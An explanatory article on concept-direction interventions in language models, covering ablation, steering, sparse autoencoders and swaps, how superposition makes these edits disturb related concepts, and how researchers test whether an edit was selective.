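# Superposition and the selectivity of concept-direction interventions in language models

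## What is a concept direction, and how do researchers intervene on one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. As it runs, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called vectors. A concept direction is a vector of the same length. Researchers take its presence in the intermediate results to represent a named concept, such as France, a language, the past tense or chemistry. They can remove the direction while the model runs, add more of it, or replace it with another, and then see how the output changes. Researchers use these interventions to test whether a model uses a direction and to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. For both purposes, an intervention's usefulness depends on how much else it changes.

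### The residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block, which computes on each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector they started from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no computation itself. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token the model is likely to produce next.

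An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, where it stays unless a later layer adds its negative, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The individual numbers have no particular meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore study directions, which can involve all the numbers at once.

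The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, recall a standard example: take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain", add "France", and the result lies close to "Paris". The difference between the first two then works as a direction for "capital of". The general claim is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

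h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed direction and each f measures how strongly the text at hand has a certain property. A property that the model represents and that varies from text to text is a feature; being written in French is one. Much evidence fits the hypothesis, but there are awkward cases. In some models the days of the week seem to lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions and so has no single direction.

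### Finding a direction

A researcher has to estimate these directions from the model's activations. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. One runs the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first:

w = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. The method needs little data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, applied it to 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

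Its weakness is that the direction also captures every other difference between the two groups. If the texts about France also mention wine more often than the other texts do, the result is partly a direction for wine, and removing it will also affect how the model represents wine. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent whether a statement is true, ran into a version of this problem. Because its statements were simple and uncontroversial, they could not separate truth from closely related features, such as being commonly believed. An edit can therefore affect unintended concepts because of the example texts alone, even without any contribution from the model's own geometry.

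The other common recipe is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs the probability that the concept is present:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the dot product (the two vectors multiplied entry by entry, then summed), b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and w is the direction at right angles to that boundary. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, gives no evidence that the model uses it for its predictions.

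Difference in means and probes detect concepts about equally well, but difference in means has given better directions for intervening. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, both methods ranked a text with the concept above a text without it about 94 percent of the time. When the researchers added the directions to the activations to make the model bring the concept into its answers, difference in means scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2 and the probe scored 0.098. Both scores were low compared with the 0.894 achieved by putting the request in the prompt. *The Geometry of Truth* also found that difference in means worked better for intervening in seven of eight experimental conditions. This is probably because a probe may lean towards any direction that makes classification easier, whereas difference in means gives the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

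It also matters whether a method finds a similar direction when the examples change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split a small set of examples in half and estimated a direction on each half. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Regularised regression, a close relative of the probe, separated new examples about as well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29.

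A more recent method starts from the model's output and needs no labelled texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the Claude models, calculates how a small change to an activation affects the model's tendency to output a given token, either immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, such as "Soccer" or "Rugby". Each direction is called a J-lens vector, after the Jacobian, the matrix that collects these effects. The basic method has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

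### More features than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent far more properties than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was only rarely active, it stored more than five, in directions that overlapped. Overlap causes interference, meaning that the reading of one feature picks up a false signal from any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.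 Interference stays low as long as few features are active together. These experiments show that superposition can occur, but its extent in a large model is harder to establish because nobody has the full list of a large model's features.

If an activation is the sum of a few overlapping directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. Its first half turns an activation h into a much longer list z of coefficients, called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each latent by a direction of its own and adds up the results, which gives an approximation ĥ of the original activation:

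z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the constants b and c to keep the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, small and the number of active latents low. The columns of D are the directions, and together they form a sparse dictionary. Training needs no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent stands for, often by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are in use. The number of latents is not a count of the model's features, since many latents may overlap and some may correspond to nothing the model uses.

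### Four interventions

Ablation by projection removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1. Then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

To remove the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v of length 1, researchers multiply v by the dot product h · v and subtract the result from h. For example, take an activation with three numbers instead of thousands, h = (11, 8, 2), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product is 11 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 13. Thirteen times v is (7.8, 10.4, 0), and subtracting this from h gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2). Nothing is left along v, since h′ · v = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The third number stays the same because it measures a direction at right angles to v. The subtraction changes the first two numbers, and it also changes the activation's dot product with other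 directions that overlap with v.

Ablating a direction v at one layer may not be enough, because a later layer can write it back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore ablates v at every layer, so that no later layer receives a component along it. The targeted behaviour still appeared in a few completions, which suggests that most of it depended on v and the rest on something else.

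Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly steering pushes the model towards the concept, or away from it if α is negative. Ablation removes exactly as much of the concept as each activation contains, whereas steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount from every activation and so can overshoot. Researchers find a good strength by trial and error. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the user's instructions. Anthropic steered with 29 dictionary directions related to social bias and political ideology, and found a middle range of strengths, common to all 29, that largely preserved the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

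With a sparse dictionary one can also set a latent to a chosen value. If the latent now has the value z, its dictionary direction is d, and the researcher wants the value t, then

h′ = h + (t − z)d

Setting t to zero ablates the latent, and a large t forces the concept on. The other latents' contributions and the reconstruction error stay the same. Ablating a latent changes nothing on text where it is inactive, because its value there is already zero. Projection, however, removes whatever lies along the direction on every text, including parts that come from other features.

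The fourth intervention is the swap. It exchanges the amounts of two concept directions in an activation and leaves the rest alone. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and compute

c = V†h, h′ = h + V(c̃ − c)

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V and c̃ is c with its two entries exchanged. The pseudoinverse gives the amounts of the two directions whose sum comes closest to h. Dot products would not do, because each would also pick up part of the other direction. In the example above, let the second direction be u = (1, 0, 0). The pseudoinverse gives 10 for v and 5 for u, and indeed 10v + 5u = (11, 8, 0); the dot products are 13 and 11. Exchanging 10 and 5 turns h into 5v + 10u plus the untouched third number, which is (13, 4, 2).

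*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the swap with a simple test. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vectors for Soccer and Rugby at every token position, it answered "Rugby". In a larger test across many categories, including countries, languages and animals, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. This success rate is high, but it doesn't measure what else the swap changed in the model.

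### Selectivity

An intervention is selective to the extent that it changes its target and leaves everything else as it was. Changes to anything else are off-target effects. Suppose a researcher ablates a direction for the French language. If the ablation is selective, the model can no longer write French, but it can still write Spanish, do arithmetic, and name Paris as the capital of France. An edit that garbled every language, or one that scrambled the activations at random, would also stop the model from writing French, but neither would be selective.

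Leaving "everything else as it was" must allow for some changes in wording. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered 42 of 50 completions in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but did not change the behaviour under study. Shi and colleagues accordingly require that any changes steering causes elsewhere be acceptable, so the researcher must decide which changes are. The researcher must also decide what the concept includes. If a model no longer connects France with the euro, one person may call that an off-target effect, while another may consider the euro part of the concept.

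An ablation can spread beyond its target for two reasons. The model may use one direction in many computations, so that the same representation of France contributes to its answers about the capital, the currency and the language. In that case, a more exact estimate of the direction will not stop the spread. Alternatively, the estimated direction may include parts of other concepts, because their features overlap with the target's or because the example texts were badly matched. A better direction, or a sparse dictionary that separates the overlapping features, might then confine the edit. Larger models might make this easier because they have more dimensions over which to spread their features, though they may also have more features to store.

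The two explanations can apply to different concepts in the same model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens vectors connect with the model's weights more broadly than other vectors do, as one would expect of representations that many parts of the model share. Most of what the model represents lies outside that group. Ablating the direction for a country that the model can name and reason about may therefore have wide effects even if the direction is chosen precisely, while ablating a grammatical feature that only a few components use may affect little else.

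## Why would removing one direction disturb other concepts?

Suppose a researcher ablates a direction for France and the model then starts making mistakes about wine. One possible cause is that the directions for France and wine are not perpendicular, so ablating France also removes part of wine, even if the vector for France is exactly right. Another is that the components the model uses to answer questions about wine take the representation of France as an input, which they would lose even if the two directions were perpendicular. The estimated direction may also be a mixture of France and wine because the example texts used to find it were badly matched.

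A bad estimate of a concept's direction makes the edit remove too little of its target and too much of something else. Define the reading of a feature as the dot product of an activation with that feature's direction. Suppose the directions for France and wine are perpendicular, and the researcher's estimate of the France direction is 0.9 times France plus 0.44 times wine. Ablating the estimate reduces the reading of wine by 19 percent (0.44 squared) and leaves 19 percent of the reading of France in place (1 minus 0.9 squared). A better estimate would reduce both errors, but it would not help against overlap or shared use.

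Shared use depends on what later layers do with a direction. Overlap is geometric, so one can calculate how much damage it should do.

### Why directions overlap

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list of feature values. Every value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h, and then tries to recover the list:

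h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The network recovers a feature by taking the dot product of h with that direction, adding a constant and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

Storing one more feature lowers the error on that feature, but once the dimensions run out, it also causes interference with the others. Without the ReLU, this interference always adds more error than storing the extra feature removes, so the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. With the ReLU, interference adds less error. When only one feature is active, any feature whose direction is more than 90 degrees away gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. A slightly negative b lets the ReLU zero small positive readings too. Interference therefore adds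 error mainly when several features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, a given pair is active together on only one input in ten thousand.

The simplest case has two features in a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. The network recovers either feature perfectly when only that feature is active. When both are active with equal values, they cancel and the network loses both. With more features and more dimensions, the trained networks arranged the feature directions in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model.

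The results on correlated features probably matter more for real concepts. Features that tend to be active together had perpendicular directions when there was room. Otherwise, their directions were close together, and in the tightest cases they merged into one. Features that exclude each other tended to overlap, mostly in opposing directions. If language models behave similarly, the directions for France and Paris might be similar for lack of space, while those for French and German text might overlap because few texts use both languages.

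### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show what ablation does to overlapping directions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the activation is w₂ and the readings along the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct feature values of 0, 1 and 0.

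Now ablate w₁. When a researcher removes a direction v of length 1, the contribution of feature k to the reading of feature j changes from wⱼ · wₖ to

wⱼ · wₖ − (wⱼ · v)(wₖ · v)

Feature 2's reading along its own direction falls from 1 to 1 − (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.75. Its interference with feature 3 grows in magnitude from −0.5 to −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. The same holds with features 2 and 3 swapped. Removing one direction from a plane leaves a line, on which features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions.

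When feature 2 is the only active feature in a text, the ablation lowers its reading by 25 percent, from 1 to 0.75. A later component that responds to anything above 0.5 will still respond, but one that needs 0.8 will stop. When features 2 and 3 are both active with value 1, each reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before the ablation and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 afterwards. The ablation erases both features, even though feature 1, the target, was never in the text. This happens because w₂ + w₃ = −w₁, so the whole activation lay along the removed direction.

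### Thousands of dimensions

Unrelated features typically overlap much less in a language model than in a plane, because the model has many more dimensions. If a feature's direction has cosine c with the ablated direction, the formula above gives a reading of 1 − c² for that feature on its own. For two random directions in d dimensions, c² is 1/d on average. In 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine is therefore about 1/64, and ablating one direction reduces an unrelated feature's reading by about 0.02 percent. A related concept with a cosine of 0.5 loses 25 percent, roughly a thousand times as much. Even among a million random directions, the one that overlaps most with the ablated direction has a cosine of about 0.08, which reduces the reading by about 0.6 percent.

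Many features are active in a real text, and each adds a little along the ablated direction. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on computing with overlapping features, puts this sum at order √(k/d) when k features are active. For a hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 0.16, while the activation has length about 10. Removing the sum changes the reading of an unrelated feature by about 0.16/64, or a quarter of one percent.

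So random overlap cannot by itself explain wide damage. If ablating the France direction worsens a model's answers about currencies, rivers and cooking, then either the directions for those concepts are much closer to the France direction than expected by chance, or the components that produce those answers use the France direction as an input, or the ablated vector was a mixture of concepts.

Concept directions often overlap more than random directions would. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, computed difference-in-means directions for 33 concepts, including ten natural languages and nine programming languages, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 9B. For their experiment they kept only pairs with a cosine below 0.1, which excluded 210 of the 528 possible pairs, or 40 percent. Activations in that model have 3,584 numbers, so two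 random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/60, and almost no random pair would reach 0.1. Some of the overlap may come from the example texts. Even at a cosine of 0.1, removing one direction weakens the other concept's signal by only 1 percent. Any damage should fall mostly on a few concepts closely related to the target. Overlap between random directions also shrinks as models get wider, though overlap in trained models may not.

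In ordinary use, overlap does harm only if both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure they call effective interference, which multiplies three numbers for each pair of features:

effective interference = overlap × frequency of being active together × average product of their values when they are

They applied it to sparse autoencoders with 16,384 directions, trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. During training, overlap between directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had selectively reduced overlap between directions that are active together. These directions come from a learned dictionary and may differ from the features the model uses.

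Ablation by projection can make a previously harmless overlap between directions harmful. Suppose the directions for French and German have a cosine of −0.5, and this overlap causes no problems as long as no text is in both languages. Projecting out French would still reduce the reading along the German direction by 25 percent on German texts. Zeroing a dictionary latent for French that is inactive on those texts would leave the reading unchanged. Overlap can therefore make two interventions on the same concept differ in selectivity, even if both use the same vector.

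### A controlled test with colours

This arithmetic is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows the true directions. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained a small network with one direction chosen in advance. The network is an autoencoder that turns a colour's red, green and blue values into an activation of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and reconstructs the colour from that activation.

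Besides the reconstruction error, training minimised a term that spreads the activations apart and a term that pulls examples labelled "red" towards the first axis. The researchers assigned this label at random, with a probability that fell steeply with distance from pure red, and only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples carried it. In the main experiment they also pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, which arranged the hues in a wheel. They trained 60 networks from different random starting points, and red was in the intended place in all of them.

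They then projected out the red direction while the network ran. In the network they selected for closer study, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 that a middle grey output would give. The errors for lime, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00. For the colours in between, the error was larger the closer the colour was to red. The theory predicts that the error is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between a colour's direction and the red direction, because projection removes a piece whose length equals the cosine, the output shifts in proportion to that length, and the error grows with the square of the shift. This prediction accounted for 95 percent of the variation in error across the 60 networks (R² = 0.95 ± 0.02) and 99 percent in the selected network.

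Fraser and Wielopolski's fit replaces the cosine with a similarity score calculated from hue, saturation and brightness. They assume that training gave similar colours similar directions, so the good fit supports that assumption and the arithmetic jointly.

Deleting red permanently was less selective, because it also damaged cyan, the opposite colour. The researchers set to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first axis, and the error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. Nothing in training had kept other colours off the axis, and the network had put cyan at its negative end, much as the toy models store two features in one dimension. Projection had spared cyan, probably because the general formula for this intervention treats an activation that points away from red as having no alignment with it. Plain projection, as the previous section defined it, removes both ends of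 an axis and would presumably have damaged cyan as well.

To fix the problem, the researchers trained new networks with five dimensions and two further terms that push every colour off the red axis, strongly at first and then more weakly. In the best network, deleting the weights raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan at 0.00. The results were less consistent than with projection, with an R² of 0.86 ± 0.15 across 60 runs.

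The experiment confirms that the damage from removing a direction is predictable when the direction is known and the layout is simple. It also shows that the removal can damage opposite concepts, which a researcher who tests only similar concepts would miss. It can't show much about crowding, because three numbers fully describe a colour and the network had four or five dimensions to represent them.

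### How the model reads a feature

The 25 percent figure for a cosine of 0.5 depends on the model reading each feature along the feature's own direction. The toy networks must do so because they use the same matrix to store and recover features. A language model has separate weights for writing and reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore give each feature two vectors: a representation vector w, which the model adds to the activation, and a probe vector b, which a later layer uses to read the feature. For clean readings, each feature's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may be far from perpendicular to one another. In the paper's example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but neither feature affects the other's probe reading.

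This changes the arithmetic of ablation. When a researcher removes a direction v, the reading of a feature with vectors w and b becomes

b · w − (b · v)(w · v)

If the probe is perpendicular to v, the second term is zero and the probe's reading of the feature does not change, even if the cosine between w and v is large. A high cosine between two concept directions is therefore a reason to check for damage, but the actual damage depends on the weights used to read the concepts.

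When a layer has more features than dimensions, its probes cannot all avoid interference from other features. In the triangle, ablating w₁ would not affect a probe for feature 2 that is perpendicular to w₁, but that probe would read feature 3 at full strength with the sign reversed. The width needed to keep such interference small depends on k, the largest number of features active at once, and ε, the largest error allowed in each reading. Random directions in a layer of width d have cosines of around 1/√d, so in the worst case, where all k interfering features shift a reading the same way, the error is about k/√d. Keeping this below ε takes a width of about k²/ε². Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough for m features, and that no linear readout can do much better, even with carefully chosen probes. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples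 the width needed, while the total number of features matters far less because it enters only through its logarithm.

A decoder that finds the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activation needs a much smaller width, proportional to k log(m/k). Shi and colleagues show the difference in the smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both, whereas the best linear decoder recovers at most half. But finding the sparsest combination takes many steps, and a neuron in the next layer can only compute a dot product, add a constant and apply a nonlinear function. According to Garg and colleagues, adding the constant and the nonlinear function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold if the readings must be right for every combination of active features.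 The ReLU in the toy models does well because its readings only have to be right on average.

Sparse decoding may explain why researchers can hope to recover features that the model's own layers could not all read cleanly in one step. But what an ablation disturbs depends on how those layers themselves read the features.

### Computing with overlapping features

A model also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study a network that must compute many ANDs at once. Each AND is active only when two given input features, such as "in French" and "about food", are both active. Storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons, but computing m features takes at least about √m.

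A network needs different parameters to compute different lists of m ANDs, so its parameters must hold enough bits to specify a list, which takes about m log m. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, each holding a few bits, so n² must be at least about m log m. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the limit is one or two million computed features, ignoring constant factors, whereas the number of features it could merely store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

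Interference is a bigger problem for computing because errors can build up. A false reading of 0.1 in one layer becomes an input to the next, and after several layers the errors may swamp the features. A construction by Hänni and colleagues, which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises, therefore follows every layer of ANDs with a layer that corrects errors. It can handle about d^1.5 features with d dimensions. Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold after each stage and get close to d². Both constructions are theoretical, but Hänni and colleagues also showed that randomly initialised networks are likely to behave like theirs, so training might produce something similar.

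If language models do correct errors in this way, the correction should also undo some of the damage from an ablation, because a small change to an unrelated feature affects the next layer just as ordinary interference does.

### Do language models damp small disturbances?

Error correction has to reduce interference without reducing the features themselves. A model that does this should respond more strongly to a disturbance along a feature's direction than to an equally large one that lies between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction and published the first test for it in large language models in June 2026.

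The researchers ran a model on 30 short web texts, took the activation at the last token in layer 2, and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations barely moved it, but beyond a certain angle the movement grew, and they recorded the angle at which it crossed a threshold. They did this for pairs of concept directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of each pair in varying proportions.

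The result for each pair is a single number p, which they obtained by fitting the curve

x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

Here x₁ is the distance a mixture had moved along direction 1 when the response crossed the threshold, divided by the distance needed along direction 1 alone, and x₂ is the same for direction 2. If p is 2, the response depends only on the overall size of the disturbance, after adjusting for the model's different sensitivity to the two directions. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger disturbance than a pure direction to cross the threshold, after the same adjustment. Superposition with error correction requires p greater than 2, because a response with p = 2 can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

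Three of the six kinds of direction tested were candidate features, and the other three were controls. The strictest control was the average difference between the two texts in 30 random pairs, so it resembled the concept directions in every way except that it had no concept.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, 33 concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
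| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Control: differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Control: directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Control: random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

For concept directions, p stayed above 2 in all six models tested, which came from different developers and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also stayed above 2 when the researchers used different layers, texts and ways of measuring the response. As they rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

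The effect is real but small. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push about 6 percent bigger than either direction alone. The true effect may be larger, since the estimated directions probably don't match the model's features exactly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

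Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other explanations for the weak response to small disturbances. It might be a general robustness that the model learned in training, or the model might pull unusual activations back towards the kind it normally produces, without treating individual features specially. They also searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p is weak evidence that a direction is a feature. The comparison with the controls does show that the models treat concept directions differently from arbitrary ones.

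For ablation, the model's weak response to small disturbances matters more than the exact value of p. Random overlap changes an unrelated feature by a fraction of a percent, and most of that change will probably disappear before the output. A concept with a cosine of 0.5 to the target can lose a quarter of its reading, and a change that large is much less likely to disappear. The experiment changed activations once, in an early layer, with many layers left to damp the change. Ablating a direction at every layer disturbs the model again each time, and few layers remain to damp the last changes.

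## How can one tell whether an intervention was selective?

Overlap mostly damages concepts closely related to the target. A researcher who ablates the direction for France is therefore more likely to find damage by asking the model about Belgium, the euro or the French language than by testing its algebra.

### What a test needs

A sound test measures general ability and performance on the target and its close neighbours, before and after the edit. It has to include the target because an edit that does nothing also has no off-target effects, and general ability because an edit that breaks the whole model also removes the target. The neighbours should include concepts with similar directions and concepts that depend on the target. They should also include opposites, because deleting red from the colour network also damaged cyan.

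The test also needs controls. Removing a random direction can change the wording of most completions, so a change in wording is weak evidence that an edit did anything specific. The direction of an unrelated concept, such as chemistry, is a stricter control because models respond more strongly to concept directions than to random ones. If ablating the chemistry direction harms the answers about Belgium as much as ablating the France direction does, little of the harm is specific to France.

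A control is fair only if it moves the activation as far as the edit does. Suppose an activation in 4,096 dimensions has length 10, and its component along the France direction has length 3. Projecting out France moves the activation by 3, whereas projecting out a random direction typically moves it by about 10/64, or 0.16. The random ablation would appear to have little effect even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. To match the edit, the researcher has to move the activation by 3 along the random direction.

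For edits with a sparse dictionary, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) considers both the size of the edit and the number of dictionary features it changes. Without limits on both, the task is trivial, because one could replace the whole activation with one from another prompt. A dictionary edit can also do damage just by replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends edits that leave the reconstruction error unchanged, like the single-latent formula given earlier.

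Finally, the researcher should test the intervention at a range of strengths. A weak intervention can look selective because it has little effect on anything, so it is best to compare two methods at strengths where they have the same effect on the target.

### An invented example

In this invented example, suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of questions about France and 88 percent of questions about neighbouring countries. The questions are open-ended, so guessing scores close to zero. Two edits are meant to remove the model's knowledge of France.

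| | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on France (%) | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy on neighbouring countries (%) | 88 | 80 | 45 |
| Share of target accuracy removed, r | | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Share of neighbour accuracy retained, s | | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Harmonic mean, 2rs/(r + s) | | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Edit B removes more of the target but destroys about half of the model's knowledge of the neighbours. The harmonic mean of the share of the target removed and the share of neighbour knowledge kept stays close to the lower of the two, so an edit must do reasonably well on both to score highly. An edit that changed nothing would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

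A general test might not distinguish edit A from edit B. If 2 percent of its questions concern neighbouring countries and the edits don't affect answers to the rest, A lowers the overall score by 0.16 percentage points and B by 0.86. In a test of 500 questions, that is about one extra wrong answer for A and four for B.

### What the general measures miss

The most sensitive general measure compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit. If p(t) is the probability of token t before and q(t) the probability after, the KL divergence is

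KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if nothing changed, it needs no labelled answers, and it registers shifts too small to change the model's answer. But it is blind to meaning. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and one other token 0.2, and the edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.09 whether the other token is "Lyon", which would be an error, or "the", which might begin "the city of Paris". A successful edit also raises the KL divergence on texts about the target, so the researcher should calculate it separately on texts that don't involve the target.

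Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because it averages over every token, it can hide severe damage to a rare topic. If one token in a thousand depends on knowledge of Belgium, and an edit cuts the probability of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05, perplexity rises by only about 0.2 percent.

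MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, has the same problem with averages. Its score also stays the same when an intervention changes the model's probabilities but not its top answer. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between two names, and they measured the difference between the names' log-probabilities instead of accuracy. Halving this difference weakens the model's preference but doesn't change accuracy as long as the right name stays ahead.

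Measuring accuracy on similar domains can reveal damage where it is most likely, but the result depends on which domains the researcher picks. One of the eight tests for sparse autoencoders in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the removal of biology knowledge. The researchers find latents that are active more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia texts, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They then measure accuracy, which should fall on questions about hazardous biology but not on categories of MMLU. For an edit like this, ordinary college biology would be a much harder test of selectivity than history.

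### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for testing whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity while leaving its other attributes alone. It contains 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers four other kinds of entity, such as verbs, whose attributes include past tense and pronunciation.

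To test a candidate representation of "continent", the researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record that part of the activation. They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite the same part with Tokyo's values. If the representation is right, the model answers "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The researchers calculate three scores:

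- Cause: the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value.
- Iso (isolation): the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle: the average of Cause and Iso.

The tests generally use only facts the model gets right without the edit. An edit that did nothing would therefore score 0 percent on Cause (changing the target attribute) and 100 percent on Iso (preserving the others), for a Disentangle score of 50 percent. On entities held out from training, a sparse autoencoder for Llama 2 7B scored 48.6 percent and replacing the entire activation scored 40.5 percent, both below the score for doing nothing. The best method, which learned a group of directions by training on both goals, scored 60.1 percent. The same kind of method trained only to change the target scored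 56.5 percent.

Reporting Cause and Iso separately is better because a method can raise one score while lowering the other. When Huang and colleagues let a method replace more dimensions, Cause generally rose and Iso fell.

None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The failure of all five methods on the same pairs suggests that the difficulty lies in the model, though better methods might still succeed.

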